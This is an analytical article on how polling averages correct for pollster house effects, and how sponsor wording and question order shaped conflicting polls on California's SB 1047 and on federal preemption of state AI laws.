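G. Elliott Morris, who has built forecasting models for The Economist, 538 and now FiftyPlusOne, prefers to estimate everything at once. Morris (2025), in *How our Trump approval polling average works*, objected that the older 538 method chained together nearly a dozen separate models. Each link can add statistical error, and it becomes hard to state how uncertain the final number is. His replacement is a single Bayesian model, meaning one that combines prior assumptions with data by the rules of probability. It has two parts:

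poll result = opinion on that day + house effect + effect of the interview method + effect of the population sampled + effect of a partisan sponsor + noise

opinion today = opinion yesterday + a small random change

The computer searches for the daily changes and the effects that together best account for all the polls. The model splits the noise into sampling error, which depends on the number of interviews, and all other error, whose size it estimates from the data. Because the whole calculation is one model, Morris can run it thousands of times with slightly different values and show directly how far off the average might be.

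The two approaches share their main ideas and usually produce similar averages. McKown-Dawson (2024), in *Are Republican pollsters “flooding the zone?”*, compared five averages with different rules for including polls, three weeks before the presidential election. VoteHub used only high-quality nonpartisan polls, Split Ticket left out Rasmussen and Trafalgar, and Silver Bulletin included both but marked them as partisan. Nationally and in the battleground states, none of the other averages differed from Silver Bulletin's by more than half a point.

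Some averages adjust much less. RealClearPolitics takes a plain average of recent polls and ignores house effects. Decision Desk HQ considers only a poll's date, its sample size, and whether a candidate's campaign commissioned it. It argues that further adjustments bring in subjective decisions, sometimes without enough data to justify one over another. That is a fair point when a pollster has published two polls, and other averages use shrinkage to address it.

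### What leaving out house effects does

The error from not adjusting depends on how far the leaning polls lean and how much of the data they supply. In October 2024 both were modest. McKown-Dawson took a list of 27 pollsters that a Democratic strategist had accused of flooding the averages to help Trump. Harris led by 3.0 points in a simple average of that month's national polls, by 2.0 among the listed firms alone, and by 3.4 without them.

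By June 2025 the gap was much wider. Strength In Numbers' *How to rig a polling average*, by Morris, compared polls from the previous month. Those from eight Republican-aligned firms, among them InsiderAdvantage, TIPP Insights and Trafalgar, put Trump's net approval 9 points higher than polls from all other firms did. Polls from left-leaning firms such as Navigator Research put it only about 2 points lower than nonpartisan polls did.

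Morris then ran his own average twice on the same data, with and without the house-effect component. On 30 June the full model put Trump at 44% approval and 53% disapproval. Without house effects it gave 45% and 52%, 2 points better for him on net. His net approval turned negative in mid-February in the full model and in mid-March without house effects. When Morris also dropped the adjustments for interview method, population and extra noise, Trump's net approval was −4, compared with −9 in the full model.

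A 9-point gap moves an average by 2 points if the leaning firms carry about 22% of the weight. If sponsors from one side supply most of the polls on a policy question, most of the gap would show up in the average.

Morris has an interest here, since his own average competes with the ones he criticises. He also decides which firms to class as partisan. But Silver Bulletin independently describes much the same problem, and Morris disclosed that the Republican-aligned firms did not differ significantly from the rest until about mid-April, which complicates his case. The firms might have changed their methods, but Morris thinks it more likely that their methods are slow to pick up changes in opinion and that the most pro-Trump firms were publishing more often. The algorithm assumes that house effects are steady, so under either explanation a lean estimated over the earlier months would have been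 too small for June.

### False trends

An average that doesn't correct for house effects can move even when public opinion hasn't, as it did with firms A and B. In early June 2025, for example, Decision Desk HQ's average briefly showed Trump's net approval above zero, up 9 points from its mid-April low. Morris traced most of the rise to new polls from sources friendly to Trump. The polls added between 1 and 5 June included a +5 from RMG Research for a pro-Trump news site, a +1 from Quantus Insights for a right-leaning blog and a +1 from Rasmussen. Over the same period, the New York Times average never rose above −4, and VoteHub's average of nonpartisan polls didn't move.

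A change in whom pollsters interview can also make a polling average jump. This happened on 1 June 2026, when FiftyPlusOne switched its generic-ballot average from registered voters to likely voters. FiftyPlusOne's *An updated generic ballot polling average for the election cycle* (2026) explains that the site later smoothed out the jump by phasing in the likely-voter figures over the year before the election.

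An average of polls on AI laws can easily move because the polls changed, even if opinion didn't. Groups commission these polls when a bill is close to a vote, so the mix of sponsors changes just when people are looking for movement in opinion. The polls also differ in whether they survey adults, registered voters or likely voters. Two waves of one pollster's survey, with the same wording and population, can therefore show that support rose, but two polls from different sponsors a month apart can't.

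### What a house effect is measured from

In the example, the loop produced net support of 7 because both firms counted equally. If A's sponsor is partisan and the analyst leaves A's polls out of the trend, as Silver Bulletin does for the generic ballot, the trend is 4 and A leans by 6 points. If B's sponsor is the partisan one and the analyst leaves out B's polls instead, the trend is 10. All three trends fit the eight polls perfectly, so you can't tell from the polls alone which is right.

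If you add any number c to the estimate of opinion on every day and subtract c from every firm's house effect, each poll's predicted result stays the same, so the polls can't reveal what c should be. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Jackman (2005), in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, a paper on Australia's 2004 election, writes that without an anchor "the model unravels". Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, works through a small example of a measurement with an unknown bias, in which the data become less informative about the true quantity as the assumptions about the bias get looser, and in the limit provide no information about it.

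Jackman used the election result as his anchor to measure each polling organisation's error. He had 66 polls from five organisations and forced his estimate of support for the governing Coalition to end at 52.74%, its actual share of the two-party vote, which is the vote after minor-party votes are passed on to the two main sides according to voters' preferences. Before the election he had instead assumed that the five organisations' errors would average out to zero. They averaged −2.8 points, so the polls as a group understated the Coalition. The right-hand column below adds those 2.8 points back to show roughly what the assumption implies for each organisation.

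| Organisation | Lean towards the Coalition, measured from the result | Lean if the five are assumed to average zero |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| ACNielsen | −1.1 | 1.7 |
| Newspoll | −2.9 | −0.1 |
| Roy Morgan | −4.9 | −2.1 |
| Australian National University online poll | −5.7 | −2.9 |

The zero-average assumption would have made Galaxy, which was almost exactly right, look as biased as the worst of the five polls, and it would have made Newspoll look perfect. Jackman also points out that pooling polls that err in the same direction makes an analyst more confident in a wrong number.

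Polling averages can also use past election results to correct for a lean. In *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts*, Branstetter, Chian and colleagues (2024) calculate each pollster's average lean against results since 2004 and subtract it from the pollster's new polls. This works only if leans last. State polls as a group leaned Republican in 2008 and 2012, Democratic over the following decade, and Republican again in November 2026. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) reported that late generic-ballot polls had Democrats ahead by about 9 points when they were on track to win the House vote by about 14. A correction based on the previous decade would have pushed most polls further from the result.

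Silver Bulletin anchors its average to a group of trusted pollsters. Highly rated nonpartisan firms influence the trend most, so their small house effects are partly by design. The New York Times/Siena College poll, for instance, had a house effect of −0.06 points in 2024. Trust in Times/Siena seems well placed. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five firms' final polls with the results of six close Senate races, and Times/Siena came closest, with an average error of 2.10 points. InsiderAdvantage, one of Morris's eight Republican-aligned firms, missed by 4.88 points, less than the nonpartisan firm Emerson, which missed by 7.15. Those two firms each polled only four of the races, so the comparison is rough, but it still shows that a partisan label is an imperfect guide to accuracy.

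Trusted pollsters can also all err in the same direction. Political Wire's *Are Midterm Polls Underestimating Republicans?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post calculation that polls have overestimated one party by an average of 2 points across the past 14 election cycles, and by 4.7 in 2020. A house-effect adjustment cannot remove an error that every poll shares, because it only corrects for differences between polls. Bon, Ballard and Baffour (2019) make the same point in *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations*, asking how an analyst could isolate such a bias without external information.

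When most polls err in the same direction, the outliers may be the accurate ones. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) found that Republican-affiliated pollsters did slightly better than others that year. It suggested that they may publish Republican-friendly numbers at most elections, which makes them look more skilled only when the average poll leans Democratic. The same reasoning applies to RealClearPolitics. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *How Elites Got the Election Wrong—and Ignored Those Predicting Trump’s Win* notes that RealClearPolitics' unweighted average missed the 2024 result by 1.8 points, less than the New York Times average did. Two years later the polls erred the other way. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, found that RealClearPolitics' final averages had the wrong candidate ahead in the Texas governor's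 race and in South Carolina's Senate race, both of which Democrats won.

### Anchors for issue polls

Polls on AI policy have no result to anchor to, because few AI bills go to voters. No sponsor of these polls has a record on AI questions that can be checked against a vote, as Stevenson did for the Senate pollsters. Election results can provide an indirect check. Pew Research Center studied how errors in measuring support for Joe Biden and Donald Trump could carry over to the issue questions in the same surveys. A test like that can detect a sample with too few Republicans, but it can't detect a slanted question, which is the larger worry in advocacy polls.

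Analysts can correct for a lean even when no vote ever reveals the true figure. For presidential approval, they measure house effects by comparing firms with pollsters whose samples have done well in elections. But dozens of firms ask about approval in nearly the same words, month after month. Few trusted pollsters ask about AI, and they seldom ask about the same bill in the same terms as the campaign groups do. When an advocacy poll differs by 20 points from a Pew or Gallup question with different wording, part of the gap may reflect a real difference between the two proposals. Sponsors also rewrite their questions from one poll to the next, so five polls from one group may not all measure the same lean.

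The remaining anchor, the assumption that errors cancel, is the weakest, yet people adopt it by default when they average every AI poll they can find. It failed in Australia even among five professional firms with no stake in the outcome. On AI, pro-caution groups publish many more polls than industry groups do. If five pro-caution polls each overstate net support for a bill by 10 points and one industry poll understates it by 10, the average is still 6.7 points too high.

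A trusted pollster's closest question is usually the best benchmark available, even though its wording differs. Anyone who reports a sponsor's lean should name the question they measured it against, and should repeat the calculation with a second benchmark if one exists. If the lean changes from 5 points to 15 when the benchmark changes, the uncertainty range for the corrected figure has to cover both results.

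## Opposing polls on one bill: California's SB 1047

Under SB 1047, any company that spent more than $100 million training an AI model would have had to write a safety plan, test whether the model could cause a catastrophe, and be able to shut it down. The state's attorney general could have sued a company that neglected these precautions if its model caused serious harm or was about to.

At least nine polls asked voters about the bill between May and September 2024, and only Bold Decision's found more opposition than support. But groups that wanted the bill to pass commissioned five of the nine and helped write a sixth, so the count doesn't settle which side was right.

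### The nine polls

The first poll came from the bill's supporters. In May, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director helped draft SB 1047, commissioned a survey. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) reported 77% support, rising to 82% after respondents were told more about the bill's main provisions. The summary leaves out the share opposed and the client's name. The American Prospect, a political magazine, identified the client.

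The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled California in July and twice in August, using online panels. In July, AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59% in support, 20% opposed and 22% not sure. The early-August poll found 65% in support and 25% opposed. For the late-August poll, The American Prospect reports 70% support but no opposition figure, so its net support can't be calculated.

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) sponsored the Bold Decision poll. It is easy to confuse with two other opponents of the bill, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Chamber of Progress. The U.S. Chamber asked the governor for a veto on 22 August, and a coalition letter described in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) made the same request six days later. When The American Prospect asked CalChamber about the poll's wording, Denise Davis defended it on the chamber's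 behalf. Bold Decision was also one of two firms that ran the chamber's annual voter survey that November, according to CalChamber's *The People's Voice* (2024).

Four more polls appeared in September, after the legislature had passed the bill. Economic Security Project Action, an advocacy group that officially backed the bill, paid for YouGov's national *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and AIPI published it as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Three universities included SB 1047 in a survey about the coming election, which USC's *State poll* (2024) reports. The fourth poll covered only Latino voters. Latino Community Foundation (2024) describes its sample, and Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows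 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) gives its figure for the bill.

| Interviews in 2024 | Sponsor | Pollster | Sample | Support–oppose (%) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | David Binder Research | 800 likely voters | 77–not given | |
| 9 July | AIPI | Online panels | 1,000 Californians | 59–20 | +39 |
| 4–5 August | AI Policy Institute | Online panels | 1,000 voters | 65–25 | +40 |
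| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | Bold Decision | 1,005 likely voters | 28–46 | −18 |
| Late August | AIPI | Not given | Not given | 70–not given | |
| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action | YouGov | 1,136 registered voters, nationwide | 78–12 | +66 |
| 12–25 September | Cal State Long Beach | Researchers there, at USC and at Cal Poly Pomona | 1,685 likely voters | 57–15 | +42 |
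| 13–14 September | AIPI, with Dean Ball | Online panels | 1,018 likely voters | 62–25 | +37 |
| Released in September | Latino Community Foundation | BSP Research | 902 Latino voters | 75–not given | |

After the governor's veto, The Guardian published an argument that support "rose over time". Support in AIPI's three polls did rise, from 59% to 65% to 70%, but between July and early August opposition also rose by 5 points as more respondents picked a side, so net support hardly moved. The late-August figure may also not be comparable with the others. The American Prospect quotes only a description of the bill from that poll, with no arguments, although the quotation may be incomplete. Support was 62% in the joint September poll, which used different wording again.

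### What doesn't explain the August gap

AIPI and Bold Decision finished their August polls a week apart, and their net figures differ by 58 points. The margin of error on that difference is about 10 points, so sampling error could explain only a small part of the gap.

Opinion didn't have time to move that far either. Both polls had finished interviewing before Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, substantially amended it on 15 August. AIPI interviewed voters and Bold Decision interviewed likely voters, but that difference can't explain the gap, since the joint poll and the universities' poll both sampled likely voters and found large majorities or pluralities for the bill.

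The answer options explain some of the gap between the polls. Bold Decision gave respondents a five-point scale with "neutral" in the middle, and 26% chose it. But even among respondents who took a side, support was 38% in Bold Decision's poll and 72% in AIPI's. The remaining explanation is what respondents read before they answered.

### What respondents read

| | AIPI, July | Bold Decision, August | Colson and Ball, September | David Binder Research, May, and YouGov, September |
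|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | Requires safety tests; makes developers liable for catastrophic harm if they took no precautions | Creates a state agency to decide how companies can develop AI | Requires safety protocols and audits; creates a state board; lets the attorney general sue | Requires safety tests before release and "reasonable safeguards" |
| Who has to comply | Companies that develop "advanced AI" | "Small startup companies", facing fines of tens of millions | Developers of "large AI models" | Companies building the "most powerful AI systems" |
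| Case for | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | None | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | No separate argument, but the description lists possible disasters |
| Case against | Red tape; firms leaving; harm to small and open-source developers | Firms leaving, with their jobs and investment | Power concentrated in fewer companies; harm to open-source AI | None |
| Order | Description, for, against | Description, against | Description, against, for | Description only |

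Respondents to the Chamber's poll read nothing about safety tests or catastrophic harm, which were the purpose of the bill. They read that small startups might have to pay the fines, although the bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million on training, more than the estimated cost of any model known at the time. Davis told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's text, and pointed to the passages on financial penalties. His reply defends the size of the fines but doesn't explain how a small startup could owe one.

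The reference to a new agency was fairer than critics allowed, because until the amendments of 15 August the bill created a Frontier Model Division inside the state government. When AIPI asked about the division separately in July, 53% supported it and 13% opposed it, compared with 74% and 5% for the safety measures. Mentioning a regulator probably reduced support for the bill somewhat in the Chamber's poll, but the mentions of startups, fines and jobs leaving the state seem to have had more influence.

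The question before it mattered too. Bold Decision told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, then asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. California had roughly 18 million jobs then, so 11 million more would have been an increase of about 60%. Eighty per cent said leading was very or somewhat important. Respondents next read that SB 1047 might drive companies away.

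Rosenblatt's summary then reports that likely voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hamper innovation and hurt jobs. The memo's five questions didn't measure this concern. It appears only in the question's text, as something "some say", so the memo presents an argument given to respondents as a view they held.

Wiener called the Chamber's poll a push poll and wrote that it "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". It wasn't a push poll by AAPOR's definition, which requires a mass calling campaign, but his complaint that it misdescribed the bill is largely right. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that the question was "really badly biased" and was surprised that it had produced only 46% opposition. Teri Olle, who directs Economic Security California, a co-sponsor of the bill, also pointed out that the question hadn't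 produced majority opposition. The Chamber gave its result to a Politico newsletter before publishing the full questions later the same day.

Supporters' polls had the opposite fault, and the clearest case came from Olle's own side. Two weeks after Olle's criticism, the YouGov poll described SB 1047 to voters in terms of the threats of a collapsing financial system, a power-grid shutdown and biological weapons, and included no argument against the bill. The description was almost identical to the one David Binder Research had used in May. Economic Security Project Action still cited the May poll as separate corroboration, without mentioning that another of the bill's co-sponsors had paid for it.

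The 80% in that release's title also needs care. It comes from a second question, which asked whether the governor should sign or reject the bill and had no "not sure" option. In the first question, 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were unsure. In the second, 80% favored signing and 20% favored rejecting, so the headline figure was slightly higher but the margin was smaller, at 60 points instead of 66.

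AIPI's July question was much more balanced than either of these, but its arguments were uneven. Supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons, while the opponents' case included the claim that supporters were "fear mongering", which is closer to an insult than a reason to vote no. AIPI's press release, *New Poll*, was worse than the poll. It states that support was "even higher" among Democrats, at 71%, and independents, at 51%, but 51% is lower than the overall 59%. It also omits the Republican figures for the bill as a whole, 44% in support and 33% opposed.

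It also highlighted 64% support among tech workers. The margin of error was 5.2 points for the whole sample and must be larger for any subgroup, so the 5-point difference between tech workers and everyone else could easily be noise. By the time the Assembly voted, Senator Scott Wiener's office was telling the press that tech workers were more likely than the general public to support the bill.

Wording also changed the answers on whether California or Washington should make the rules. When Bold Decision asked where policies for safe AI are "best addressed", 51% chose the federal level and 25% the state. In the joint poll, 47% agreed that California should take the lead if Congress did nothing, while 34% wanted only the federal government to act. These answers are compatible, because someone can prefer a federal law and still want a state law until there is one. Neither result alone therefore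 shows what voters think of state rules.

### A poll written by both sides

In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a dispute design a study together so that neither side can blame the result on the other's method. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which is sympathetic to the bill's supporters, uses the term for the poll that Colson and Ball wrote. AIPI acknowledged in its release that its earlier polls had drawn criticism.

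In the first joint question, respondents read about audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, then a serious argument against the bill, then the case for it. Net support was +37, close to the +39 and +40 in AIPI's own polls in July and early August. If AIPI's wording had created its majorities, Ball's involvement should have reduced them noticeably. Changing the order of the arguments doesn't seem to have mattered much, though too many other things changed at once to be sure.

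The poll then set out further arguments and asked respondents which side they agreed with more. The next question also named prominent people and organisations on each side.

| Poll | Support or oppose | Which side's arguments | Which side, with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | 59–20 (+39) | 57–16 (+41) | Not asked |
| AI Policy Institute, early August | 65–25 (+40) | 70–16 (+54) | Not asked |
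| AIPI and Ball, September | 62–25 (+37) | 54–28 (+26) | 48–33 (+15) |

The middle column shows Ball's influence. When AIPI wrote the opponents' arguments alone, respondents sided with the bill's supporters by 41 and 54 points. When Ball, an opponent of the bill, helped write them, the lead was 26 points. The joint version used different arguments, including ones about concentrated power, attention to present harms, and leaving long-term risks to the national government. The polls took place weeks apart and the bill changed in between, so Ball's involvement doesn't explain all of the difference, but a critic is probably better than an advocate at finding persuasive opposing arguments.

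The bill's lead fell by another 11 points when the question named supporters and opponents. The supporters included the Los Angeles Times, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Elon Musk. The opponents included two Democrats, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and then San Francisco mayor London Breed. The lead fell from 37 points to 18 among Democrats, but only from 11 to 9 among Republicans. The same question also warned of burdensome regulation and harm to startups, but one would expect that to move Republicans at least as much. The names are therefore the likelier cause, and many respondents seem to have followed politicians they trusted.

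Net support thus fell by 22 points within a single interview, and both authors had helped to frame the answers. Writing the questions together didn't stop AIPI from putting the most favourable of the three results in its title, "2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it". The last question would have given a ratio of about 1.5.

### Which result to use as the benchmark

The universities' poll is the only one of the nine that fairly clearly meets the definition of a benchmark poll, since nothing suggests that Cal State Long Beach had a position on the bill. But USC's release doesn't give the question's wording. It describes SB 1047 as requiring developers to "adopt safety measures", and if that was all respondents read, the +42 result is probably too high. The joint poll has the best-vetted wording, but AIPI ran and published it, and presumably paid for it.

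The choice of benchmark matters most for judging AIPI. Its early-August result is 2 points less favourable to the bill than the universities' poll, 3 points more favourable than the joint poll's first question, and 25 points more favourable than that poll's last question. The Chamber's result is less favourable than all three, by 60, 55 and 33 points respectively. A forecaster who uses either of the first two benchmarks will conclude that the Chamber's question caused nearly all of the August gap between AIPI and the Chamber, while one who uses the last will find the two polls off by similar amounts.

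The joint poll's first question is better for comparing toplines because, like the August polls, it asks whether respondents support or oppose the bill. The last question is closer to what voters would think after hearing a campaign, but it asks which side they agree with. Part of the fall from +37 to +15 may therefore come from the change in question rather than the new information.

Ball was also only one of the bill's many critics. The first question's main argument against the bill is that it would harm open-source AI, whose developers publish their models for others to use. The Chamber cared about jobs and investment, and nobody from a business group agreed to the wording. Colson accepted a question that gave the bill's full title, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which may have raised support slightly before any argument appeared.

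No question wording could make up for how little most people knew about SB 1047. In Bold Decision's poll, 87% had heard a lot or some about AI recently, but neither that memo nor AIPI's July topline includes a question on whether respondents had heard of the bill. The July answers suggest that many hadn't. At the start of the survey, 22% were unsure whether they supported the bill. Later, after reading about its contents and the arguments on both sides, 38% were unsure whether their legislators should vote for it. People will still give an opinion if the question requires one. When AIPI asked if the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without listing "not sure" as an answer, 60% called it "just right".

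A better adversarial collaboration would test the wordings directly. The pollster would randomly give half the sample the Chamber's question and half AIPI's in the same survey, so that only the wording differed. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error of the difference in net support would be about 5.4 points, small enough to show how much of a 58-point gap comes from wording. A third group could answer the jointly written version. Nobody appears to have done this for SB 1047. It would have cost little more than an ordinary poll, but both sides would have had to agree beforehand to publish every result and decide which one would go in the headline.

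## Three polls in November 2025 on blocking state AI laws

In November 2025 Republican leaders in Congress were looking for a way to add preemption of state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, which funds the military. Congress passes that bill every year, so a provision that would lose a vote of its own has a better chance inside it. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that summer against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, showed interest in using the defence bill, and a draft executive order with a similar aim leaked on 20 November. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), Congress again failed to act and President Trump signed the order on 11 December.

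Three campaigning organisations polled on blocking state AI laws within about a week of each other. Nobody had published the text of the provision when the first poll came out, so the sponsors had to describe the idea in their own words. The table compares the main questions from the Institute for Family Studies, TechNet and Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines*.

| | Institute for Family Studies | TechNet | Demand Progress |
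|---|---|---|---|
| Pollster | YouGov | Morning Consult | Tavern Research |
| Interviews | Before 21 November | 22–24 November | 24–25 November |
| Sample | 1,000 | 1,978 registered voters | 2,257 likely voters |
| Question | Support or oppose Congress adding a block on state AI regulation to a military spending bill | Prefer one national policy or 50 state policies | Should states be allowed to make their own AI laws |
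| Result | 19% support, 57% oppose | 71% national, 29% states | 35% no, 52% yes |
| Not sure | 24% | Not offered | 12% |

A forecaster who treated all three as polls on preemption would find net support of +42 in the TechNet poll and −38 in the Institute for Family Studies poll. That 80-point gap is even wider than the one on SB 1047.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

The three results can all be true, because TechNet's question doesn't mention blocking state laws. A voter can want a national AI policy and also want California to be free to add to it.

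Demand Progress asked about this distinction later in its survey. One answer described a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed with stricter rules. The other described a federal ceiling, a single standard that states could not add to. In response, 53% of respondents chose the floor, 34% chose the ceiling, and 13% were unsure. So 87% chose some form of federal standard, but TechNet's question had no option for people who wanted a floor.

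If TechNet's respondents held the same views, those who wanted a ceiling and those who were unsure would together make up 47%. Even if all of them picked the single national policy, the other 24 points of TechNet's 71% would have to come from people who wanted a floor, nearly half of that group.

Other questions gave similar results. In the May 2025 poll by Common Sense Media and the firm Echelon Insights, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. In TechNet's own survey, 70% agreed with a statement that national standards would be crucial and could still let states address their residents' concerns. That was one of the highest figures in the survey, but TechNet left it out of its memo.

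Demand Progress also asked about a compromise in which Congress would block state laws but require the major AI companies to be transparent. 31% thought a federal standard would justify stopping the states, and 56% still wanted states to be able to add rules.

The survey began with 2,257 people, but only 1,529 answered the later question on floors and ceilings, and only 1,468 answered the one on the compromise. Demand Progress doesn't explain the drop. Most likely, people quit partway, and those who finish a long political survey may care more about politics than those who don't. But the results of both questions are close to the 52–35 result from the full sample, so the drop probably didn't matter much.

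### TechNet's questionnaire

TechNet's national-or-states question was the tenth that respondents answered. Just before it, TechNet asked them which country leads in AI, how concerning it would be if adversaries such as China were winning, and how worried they were that other countries were moving faster. Among these questions, TechNet also asked whether they agreed that a single national standard would give companies clear rules and keep the country competitive, and 69% did. Respondents had therefore already been given a reason to choose the national policy before TechNet asked for their preference.

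Respondents had to pick a side "even if neither is exactly right", and "don't know" was not an option. In experiments in the 1970s, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that when "don't know" is offered, a fifth of respondents or more often choose it, while the balance among the rest usually changes little. The share was similar in TechNet's survey, where 19% chose "don't know" on the earlier statement about a national standard.

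If a fifth of voters had no view and split evenly when forced to choose, a "don't know" option would have changed the result from 71–29 to 61–19, leaving the 42-point margin the same. Forcing a choice inflates the margin only if people without a view tend to pick the answer that sounds better. They may well have done so here, since "a single national development policy" sounds tidier than 50 states "mandating" their own.

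TechNet next reminded respondents that state legislatures had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year, and in the same question called this a "fragmented system of AI laws", although most bills never become law. It repeated the reminder before several agree/disagree statements. Each respondent saw ten such statements over the whole survey, and agreeing with any of them favoured TechNet's position. Between 60% and 72% agreed with each statement.

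Those numbers are hard to interpret because of agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it asserts. People do this out of politeness or to save effort, especially when they know little about the subject. In a Pew Research Center experiment, 55% agreed that the best way to ensure peace is through military strength, but only 33% picked that statement when they had to choose between it and one in favour of diplomacy. Pollsters usually address this bias by offering two opposing statements, as Pew did, or by reversing half of the items. TechNet reversed none, so some of the people who agreed that state rules would hold back small companies might also have agreed that states understand their residents best.

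TechNet varied the wording of one statement. About half the sample read that individual states should not control AI development for the rest of the country, while the other half read a version that referred to "large states like California or Texas". In the first group, 64% agreed and 17% disagreed, compared with 60% and 23% in the second. Net agreement was about 10 points lower when the two states were named, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Residents of those states may have disliked the second version. The wording change moved the result more than all of TechNet's arguments did.

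Those arguments came between the first national-or-states question and a repeat of it near the end. Only one of the twelve questions in between made the case for state laws, in a single sentence saying that federal regulation is too slow and states should lead. TechNet then noted that people sometimes change their minds during a survey and asked for their preference again "after learning more". The result was 75–25, up 4 points in support and 8 in the margin.

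The repeated question measures how far one side's arguments move people over a few minutes without a reply from the other side. The same people answered both times, so the rise is probably not sampling noise. It may understate the arguments' effect, because people like to be consistent with an answer they have just given, or overstate it, because the introduction invited them to change. It doesn't estimate what voters would think after a real campaign, in which opponents would reply. In the SB 1047 poll that a supporter and a critic wrote together, arguments and endorsements from both sides cut the bill's lead by 22 points.

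The rise was small, so the twelve questions clearly didn't create the majority. But the first answer already reflected the wording of the choice and the earlier questions about China, so it isn't a neutral baseline. TechNet could have gotten one by asking a random half of the sample this question before any others.

In a University of Maryland survey, respondents read the case for regulating AI and the case against it, including the claim that companies can address risks faster than government, before giving a final view. The arguments for regulation did better, and 79% favoured requiring AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test before use. That poll was about regulation in general, not preemption, but its final figure is a fairer guide to considered opinion than TechNet's 75% because respondents read both sides.

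### What the memo changed

TechNet published its memo and topline together, and the memo gives a question number after most claims, so readers can check those claims against the topline. The memo opens with the 75% from the repeated question and omits the 71% from the first time it was asked. The difference is only 4 points, but the memo's opening also doesn't show that respondents had been given a long series of arguments before the repeat.

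The memo makes a bigger change to the statement on security. In the survey, 68% agreed that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to identify vulnerabilities and "should not set national security standards" for AI. The memo's heading describes this as overwhelming agreement that states and localities shouldn't set "security standards", and the bullet below it also drops "national". Few people expect a county to run national security, so the original statement was fairly uncontroversial. Without "national", the claim covers state laws on protecting chatbot users' data or testing AI models for dangerous flaws.

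The statement also combines two ideas, that states may lack expertise and that they should not set standards. A respondent who agrees with only the first has no good way to answer.

The memo reports that 69% of voters are concerned that other countries are moving faster on AI, but the question was worded as if this might be happening. When TechNet asked who is ahead, 48% named the United States and 25% named China. The memo omits this result. It also cites the wrong question number for the 69%, though the figure is correct.

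### The other two sponsors

The Institute for Family Studies accurately described preemption as part of "a military spending bill", but this wording combined two questions. Respondents may have opposed blocking state laws, attaching an unrelated measure to military funding, or military spending itself. The question also did not mention any federal rules that would replace the state ones. Supporters of preemption would say that such rules are the point, but the provision's text did not yet exist, so no one could check whether it included them.

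The institute's summary claims "majorities across parties", but its own figures show that 70% of Harris voters and only a 43% plurality of Trump voters opposed the provision. Another 25% of Trump voters supported it, and 32% were unsure.

The Institute for Family Studies press release *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) gives no interview dates and offers the full methodology only on request, so readers can't see what came before the preemption question. Toscano and Stone (2026), two of the institute's own researchers, write in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that attitudes often shift slightly during a survey and that the order of questions "matters greatly". The release also cites a September 2025 poll as evidence of opposition to preemption. That poll asked whether Congress should put child safety ahead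 of legislation to advance and subsidise the AI industry, with preemption as an example, so its 9-to-1 result is weak evidence of views on preemption alone.

Demand Progress's main question was the most even-handed of the three. Demand Progress told respondents that a bill in Congress would prevent states from passing AI laws, then offered matching answers that states should or should not be allowed to make them. The survey's order was less neutral, because respondents had just said whether they trusted AI companies on safety (70% didn't) and whether large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy (78% thought so).

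Later questions mentioned the parties, and five of them began with a statement to Democrats that the bill came mainly from Donald Trump and some Republicans. Democrats had favoured letting states legislate by 57% to 30% on the main question, which did not include this statement. After the statement, 70% wanted their leaders to oppose the bill and 15% wanted them to support it.

Republicans reacted the opposite way. They had favoured state laws by 47% to 41%, but when a later question set out a Republican and a Democratic argument about the defence bill, they sided with the Republican one by 44% to 32%. The two questions also differed in other ways, so party labels may not account for the whole change. But the labels were realistic, since the fight in Congress ran largely along party lines. Polls without party labels will therefore tend to overstate how far Republican voters would resist preemption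 once their leaders campaign for it.

Demand Progress's press release headlined the answers from Democrats and independents, and left out both the 52–35 result and the one on floors and ceilings. It said that 79% of independent voters wanted Democratic leaders to oppose preemption, but the topline shows that only people who had called themselves Democrats were asked this question. The "independents" were people in that group whom some other measure, which the topline doesn't explain, classed as independent. There were probably around a hundred of them, judging by how little they moved the total. Among all independents, the main question gave 54% to 34% for state laws, a clear lead but far from 79%.

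### Other polls on the same choice

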